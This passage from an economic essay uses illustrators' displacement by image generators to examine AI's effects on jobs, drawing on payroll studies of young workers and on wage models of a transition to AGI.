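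During the streaming boom, companies ordered series mainly to attract subscribers. Many later decided that they had been spending too much and ordered fewer shows. Pixar's largest layoffs, in 2024, came after Disney told the studio to stop making streaming series and return to feature films. Artists lost work because there were fewer productions, not because each one needed fewer artists.

Pixar's cuts in 2026 are harder to explain this way. *Toy Story 5* and *Hoppers* had earned almost $1.2 billion by July, so the studio wasn't short of customers. A longtime employee told Lang that Pixar will limit future films to 16,500 person-weeks of work, down from a range of 18,500 to more than 20,000. That cut of about 11 percent or more per film would reduce employment even if Pixar made as many films as before.

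The new schedule, which employees described as "long and lean", could reduce the number of people at the studio by a much larger percentage than the work per film. If Pixar used to spend 20,000 person-weeks on a film over 100 weeks, it needed 200 people at a time. If it now spreads 16,500 person-weeks over 130 weeks, it needs only 127. The work per film would fall by 17.5 percent, and the number of people working on it at any one time by 37 percent.

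AI could produce a saving of 11 to 18 percent, judging by the earlier estimates for in-betweening and colour, though those steps hardly exist at Pixar. Simpler scenes, fewer rewrites or unpaid overtime could produce the same saving. The figure is also a limit set in advance, so it doesn't measure work already saved. During the April layoffs, Disney's chief executive, Josh D'Amaro, said he wanted a "technologically-enabled workforce", but nobody quoted in the report says that AI replaced Pixar's artists.

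A count of the hours each department worked on similar films would be better evidence. If AI were causing the cuts, hours should fall most in the steps where the studio uses it. Cuts to reduce debt would more likely fall on the most expensive teams.

### Which findings really conflict

The survey results and the earnings data can be consistent. In a hypothetical group of 100 illustrators who each earn £30,000, clients replace some of the work of 46 with AI. Of those, 34 find enough other work to make up for it, and the other 12 lose 40 percent of their income. Nine of the unaffected illustrators use AI to earn 20 percent more. Average income falls by only 3 percent, to £29,100. A survey about lost work would show 46 percent affected, a survey about lost income would show 12 percent, and a study of earnings with large standard errors would find no clear change.

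Surveys of AI use disagree mostly because they define artists differently. About one in four artists in Makridis's data used AI frequently, but that group includes art directors, producers and musicians. In the Freelance League's survey, where most respondents drew for a living, 62.9 percent didn't use AI and had no plans to start. Unseen Japan's *20% of Japan’s Manga Artists and Illustrators Say AI Has Cut Their Income* describes another Japanese survey in which most manga artists and illustrators disliked AI, while web and graphic designers tended to find it useful.

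The growth in job adverts that Adobe reports is harder to reconcile with the official job losses. Adverts can increase while employment falls, for example if more people quit and employers replace only some of them. But the official counts use the same method every month, while Adobe changed its source between its only two counts, so the official figures deserve more weight.

The most important disagreement is about freelancers' earnings. The Upwork records show that image workers had lost jobs and income by April 2023 relative to freelancers in other occupations. Makridis's household data, which include freelancers, show no such loss for exposed artists that year. Upwork's workers may be unusual, or they may have found clients elsewhere. The language-model index may also have hidden a real loss. Tax records that followed the same illustrators from 2021, including those who left the profession,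 could show which explanation is right.

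## What carries over to more general AI

Seven features of illustrators' work affected how quickly image generators displaced them, and few other occupations have all seven. No study has measured each feature's effect separately, so the effects in this table are inferences from the artists' records.

| Feature | Effect on displacement | Others who share it |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers order one job at a time | Faster | Freelance writers, translators, voice actors |
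| The product is a digital file | Faster | Programmers, bookkeepers, writers |
| Mistakes cost little | Faster | Writers of product descriptions and social media posts |
| The work needs no licence | Faster | Programmers, customer-service staff, most translators |
| Many people want to do it | Pay falls faster, orders more slowly | Musicians, actors, novelists |
| Buyers can judge the result at a glance | Faster | Photographers, web designers |
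| Many people object to AI | Slower | Actors, musicians, novelists |

Brookings explains that staff jobs adjust later than freelance orders because employment contracts are rigid and employees also attend meetings, answer emails and deal with clients. A large supply of willing artists keeps human-made pictures cheap, which gives buyers less reason to switch to AI, but it also makes it hard for any one artist to refuse a lower offer.

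A licensing requirement can protect a job without stopping AI from reducing the hours of human work in it. In India, a person must still sign a company's statutory audit, but according to Ravindran and colleagues, AI tools increasingly do the routine bookkeeping.

The cost of mistakes matters most when checking is also expensive. A buyer saves money by using AI if

a + c + p × D < H

where a is the price of the AI's work, c the cost of checking it, p the extra risk of a mistake that nobody catches, D the damage from such a mistake, and H the price of a person's work. In an invented example, a blog picture costs 5 cents to generate and $1 worth of time to look over, and a 5 percent risk of a $10 embarrassment adds 50 cents. The total is $1.55, against $50 for an illustrator.

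A translator might charge $200 for a medicine leaflet. An AI translation costs 5 cents, but a bilingual checker adds $80 and a 1 percent risk of a $50,000 recall adds an expected $500, so the translator is cheaper than the AI's total of about $580. If better AI cuts the risk to 0.1 percent, that total drops to about $130. The translator then loses the job, and the only paid human work left is the checker's $80.

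### Translators, writers, customer-service staff and programmers

Translators resemble illustrators in most of the relevant ways, but a buyer who doesn't read both languages can't judge a translation at a glance. That may be why agencies kept paying translators to edit machine output, though at lower rates. Demand for translation also grew in ways that gave translators little work. Brookings cites research showing that machine translation on eBay increased international trade, but few sellers would have hired a translator for a single listing.

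Freelance writers on Upwork lost about as much after ChatGPT's launch as image workers lost after DALL-E 2's. The two technologies arrived months apart and affected different people, so the similar results suggest that how clients buy the work matters more than whether it is text or pictures. But both results come from a single site.

Customer-service staff are mostly employees, and a bad answer can lose a customer. AI also saves less money in customer service than in illustration. Ravindran and colleagues say an Indian call-centre agent costs 8 to 20 rupees a minute and a professionally run voice AI costs 4 to 9. They describe the agent as four to five times as expensive, but these ranges imply about twice. By comparison, a human-made picture often cost at least a hundred times as much as an AI-made one. Call centres may therefore see "so-so" automation, in which workers lose tasks but prices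 hardly fall. Ravindran and colleagues cite the payments company Klarna as a business that automated customer service too far and had to reverse course.

Beginners in customer service gained the most from an AI assistant. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, describes a study in which an AI assistant made call-centre agents 15 percent more productive on average. Novices and less skilled agents resolved 30 percent more issues an hour, while the most skilled did not improve. Even so, employment of young customer-service workers has fallen since late 2022. If the number of calls doesn't grow, a company with more productive beginners needs fewer of them.

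Demand is more likely to grow for programming. SIEPR reports that job adverts for software developers grew faster over the past year than those for other occupations, and that employment in coding-heavy occupations is still rising, though more slowly than before. Yet employment of young developers has fallen. Companies apparently want more software but prefer experienced people to supervise its production. Code is also harder to judge than a picture, because a program can pass its tests and fail months later.

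### Young workers on American payrolls

The most widely discussed evidence on beginners comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The paper uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, and ranks occupations by their exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the rest.

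0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81

Employment of young people in exposed jobs was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with their peers' employment. The shortfall was 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent.

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Base pay barely changed, though the data exclude bonuses. The losses were largest in occupations where people mostly have the AI model Claude do tasks for them, with no such pattern where they use it to help with their own work.

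The researchers got similar results when they ranked occupations by exposure to image generation, which makes the study more relevant to artists than one based only on language models. But the study leaves out freelancers and over-represents large companies, so it can't show what happened to most illustrators.

Critics mostly dispute that AI is the cause. In EIG's *Looking for the Ladder*, the economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet call the AI explanation flawed. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* summarises their evidence that adverts for jobs exposed to AI began to fall in 2022, as interest rates rose and before ChatGPT's release. Other critics blame remote work, the pandemic or overhiring by technology companies, according to Fortune (2026).

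In the payroll data, employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Interest rates explain little of this gap. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates only narrows the gap to 17.8 points, and it kept widening after rates peaked.

Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation, because exposed jobs employ far more graduates and adjusting for this cuts the estimate from 18 points to 9. The adjusted figure understates AI's effect if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that universities teach. But graduates may have been struggling for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, in which case the unadjusted figure overstates it.

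National surveys show a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the payroll sample but only 2 in the American Community Survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) traces the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration.

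Unemployment among recent graduates has not clearly risen either. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined June to August 2026, when new graduates look for their first jobs. They found no significant increase in unemployment relative to earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees, even when they counted people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. This conflicts less with the payroll study than it seems, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café still counts as employed.

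*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study by the investment company Apollo, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the payroll data. It reports that occupations exposed to AI had 6.7 percent lower real wage growth after 2023 and no detectable change in employment. An occupation's average pay can change when the mix of people working in it changes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly avoided this problem by tracking employees who stayed at the same company, and found only small differences in pay.

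Records from other countries also point to fewer openings for beginners. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hires of young people in France fell more in occupations exposed to AI, while companies that used AI intensively had about the same total employment as others. Using data from 41 countries, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) found in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* that companies that adopted AI ended up with a smaller share of junior staff, mainly because they employed more people in senior roles. A falling junior share therefore doesn't always mean that junior jobs disappeared.

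AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some exposed jobs, but the education adjustment and the national surveys both suggest the reduction is less than 19 percent.

### When AI can do the next job too

Displaced workers limit their losses by moving to the best job still open to them. An illustrator who earns $50,000 a year might otherwise earn $42,000 as a web designer, $38,000 in an office or $30,000 in a warehouse. If AI takes over only illustration, the illustrator loses $8,000 a year. If it also takes over web design and office work, the loss is $20,000, and probably more, because displaced web designers and office workers would also compete for warehouse jobs. All the evidence about artists comes from years when most other jobs were still open to them.

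New kinds of work may not solve this problem. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) break jobs down into very small operations and argue that new jobs only recombine old ones. Writing prompts, for example, involves choosing a goal, writing, reading and judging the result, all of which people did before. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do everything people can do, could therefore do each new job as soon as it appeared.

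Korinek and Suh's model describes a race between automation and investment. With the settings they use, output is

Y = A / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L)

where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is capital such as machines and data centres, L is the number of workers and A is productivity. The wage is the output that one more worker would add. Automation raises output but crowds people into fewer tasks, which lowers the wage once it has gone far enough. More capital raises the wage, because it makes people scarce again relative to machines.

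The formula holds while K/L is greater than Φ/(1 − Φ). Beyond that point there are too many people for the tasks machines can't do, so some of them compete with machines directly, and the wage falls to what a unit of capital earns. Korinek and Suh start with machines doing 61 percent of tasks. If the wage at that point is 100, their settings imply:

| Tasks machines can do | Wage, same capital | Wage, twice the capital |
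|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 146 |
| 70% | 83 | 156 |
| 80% | 44 | 119 |
| 90% | 36 | 37 |
| 100% | 36 | 36 |

Doubling the capital more than makes up for automation up to 80 percent, but it makes almost no difference at 90. Korinek and Suh then simulate four futures:

| Scenario | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| Machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | They rise by about 2% a year |
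| Machines can do everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Machines can do everything within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Machines soon take over many tasks, but some always remain | They collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

With these settings, wages can grow in the long run as long as some tasks always remain and machines take over less than 18 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Korinek and Suh chose the settings to illustrate the model, so the threshold is not a measurement. Their model also has one household that owns all the capital and gets richer even when wages collapse, whereas an illustrator with no savings would get poorer.

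### Pay when computing power can replace anyone

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, asks what people would earn if AI could do all work but computing power were limited. In his model, pay can't exceed

v × q

where q is the computing power needed to do the person's work and v is the value of what each unit of that power could otherwise produce. If an hour of someone's work takes computing power that could otherwise produce $20 worth of goods, no employer will pay more than $20 for it. Pay stays above zero because computing power remains valuable. But it no longer rises with the economy, and labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero as computing power grows.

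Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Energy production is a bottleneck. His examples of supplementary work include design, arts and crafts, literature and customer support. In his account, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work.

People would keep work that AI could also do only by charging less than the computing would cost. An ordinary picture costs a few cents to generate, so artists could make a living only from work that is much harder to generate or that buyers want a person to make.

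Restrepo argues that workers as a group would still earn at least as much as before, because people in a zone without AI could go on producing what they produce now, and employers outside it would have to match the wages inside. The argument fails if other resources are scarce, because the AI economy could outbid the zone for land or energy. Total wages can also rise while one skill loses nearly all its value.

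How suddenly pay falls depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, companies automate gradually and wages change smoothly. If it is plentiful but nobody knows how to automate a task, employment in that task drops as soon as someone works out how. Illustration was closer to the second case, because Stable Diffusion could run on a home computer the day it was released.

### Could people stay scarce?

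Some writers, including Noahpinion in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, expect well-paid work to survive. One common argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two countries gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. On this view, AI should do the work where its lead over people is greatest, and people should do the rest.

Restrepo replies that AI's output would keep growing while the amount of human work stayed the same. If growth needed something people made, the economy would run short of it. AI would then have to make it too, and AI's costs would set the price. People would be in a similar position to a small country that trades with a very large one.

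Slow progress in robotics could keep physical labour scarce for longer. This resembles the scenario in which wages collapse and later recover, because displaced office workers would first compete for physical jobs. If 30 of every 100 workers moved into the jobs held by the other 70, the labour supply for those jobs would rise by 43 percent. Pay would hold up only if demand for that labour rose by about as much.

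People may also insist on human work for its own sake. Korinek and Suh call jobs that society could reserve for humans, such as those of priests and judges, "nostalgic jobs". In their model, enough of these jobs would keep wages growing even after machines could do everything. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas gives the example of Starbucks, which is hiring more baristas per café and rolling back automation because customers value hospitality.

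Restrepo doubts that a preference for human work would survive a large difference in quality. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. The artists' case suggests that the preference exists but is too narrow to support a whole occupation. Fans kept commissioning artists they knew, while businesses bought AI stock images at the same price as human ones.

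### Uneven abilities and falling costs

AI helps a great deal with some tasks but worsens results on others, according to research that SIEPR reviews. In one experiment, researchers gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI assistant. The less skilled ones had lower revenues and profits than entrepreneurs without it, because they followed generic advice that didn't suit their businesses.

Uneven abilities matter because most projects combine many tasks. If a project needs five tasks and AI has an independent 50 percent chance of completing each, it finishes the project alone 3 percent of the time. At 80 percent, it would finish 33 percent of projects. Most projects therefore still need people while AI is unreliable, which protects their jobs, but that protection could weaken quickly as AI improves. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI's score on software-engineering benchmarks rose from 4.4 percent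 in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024.

Falling prices could weaken it further. If the price of AI work dropped tenfold every year, work that costs $1,000 an hour today would cost $100 after one year and $10 after two. It would cost less than an employee paid $30 an hour after about 18 months.

Costs in real jobs may fall more slowly than that, because companies also pay for checking and integration. The consultancy Gartner, cited by Ravindran and colleagues, expects AI customer service to cost more than $3 per resolved case by 2030, more than many offshore agents cost. It expects data-centre costs to rise and AI companies to end the subsidised prices they now use to win customers. Falling costs also matter for Restrepo's result, which assumes that the computing power needed for each job eventually stops falling. If it kept falling, the ceiling on pay could fall too.

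### Forecasts from the artists' case

The artists' experience supports four forecasts for occupations whose central task AI learns to do.

1. Freelance orders fall before payroll employment. Upwork's image workers lost jobs within a year of DALL-E 2's announcement. Among young employees in exposed jobs, SIEPR notes, the decline became notable only in 2024 once researchers adjusted for other causes. A clear fall in an occupation's payroll employment while freelance orders for the same work held steady would refute this. Freelance rates should also fall early, but the evidence for that is weaker, since pay per job on Upwork had hardly changed by April 2023.

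2. Companies stop hiring beginners before they dismiss experienced staff. The American and French records fit this. A wave of dismissals among experienced workers while junior hiring held up would count against it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite one study with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California, so this forecast is already under some pressure.

3. Incumbents lose income even where the market grows. This happened to artists who didn't use AI on the stock marketplace, where total sales rose. Records that followed the same workers and showed their incomes rising along with the market would refute it. Experienced programmers are the group to watch, because demand for software is growing and AI is taking over more of the coding.

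4. Checking AI's work pays less than the original work did, and the demand for it shrinks as AI improves. Translators' experience is the main support. Checkers who still earned the old rates several years after buyers began accepting unchecked work would refute it.

### Why art may be a poor guide

Illustration is an extreme case, because five of its seven features made displacement faster and most jobs lack several of those five. For example, a wrong dose or a faulty bridge design can kill someone, so employers need a person to take responsibility, whereas a bad picture is usually just ugly. Broad unemployment statistics are consistent with illustration being unusual. According to SIEPR, unemployment rose between 2022 and 2026 by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of American occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth.

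Demand for art may also be a poor guide to demand for other goods. An economy can grow without more illustrations, but not without energy or food. As long as AI can do only part of the work of producing such essentials, the people who do the rest could earn more for years, even as illustrators earn less.

The artists' case could also lead readers to underestimate the harm from general AI. Artists displaced by image generators could still move into other occupations, and many buyers disliked AI art enough to keep paying human artists. Few customers are likely to object to AI preparing a spreadsheet or resetting a password.

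These objections are strong reasons not to use artists to predict how many jobs AI will eliminate, or how soon. They count less against the forecast that companies will hire fewer beginners before they dismiss experienced staff, because that pattern has already appeared among salaried employees whose work has little in common with illustration.
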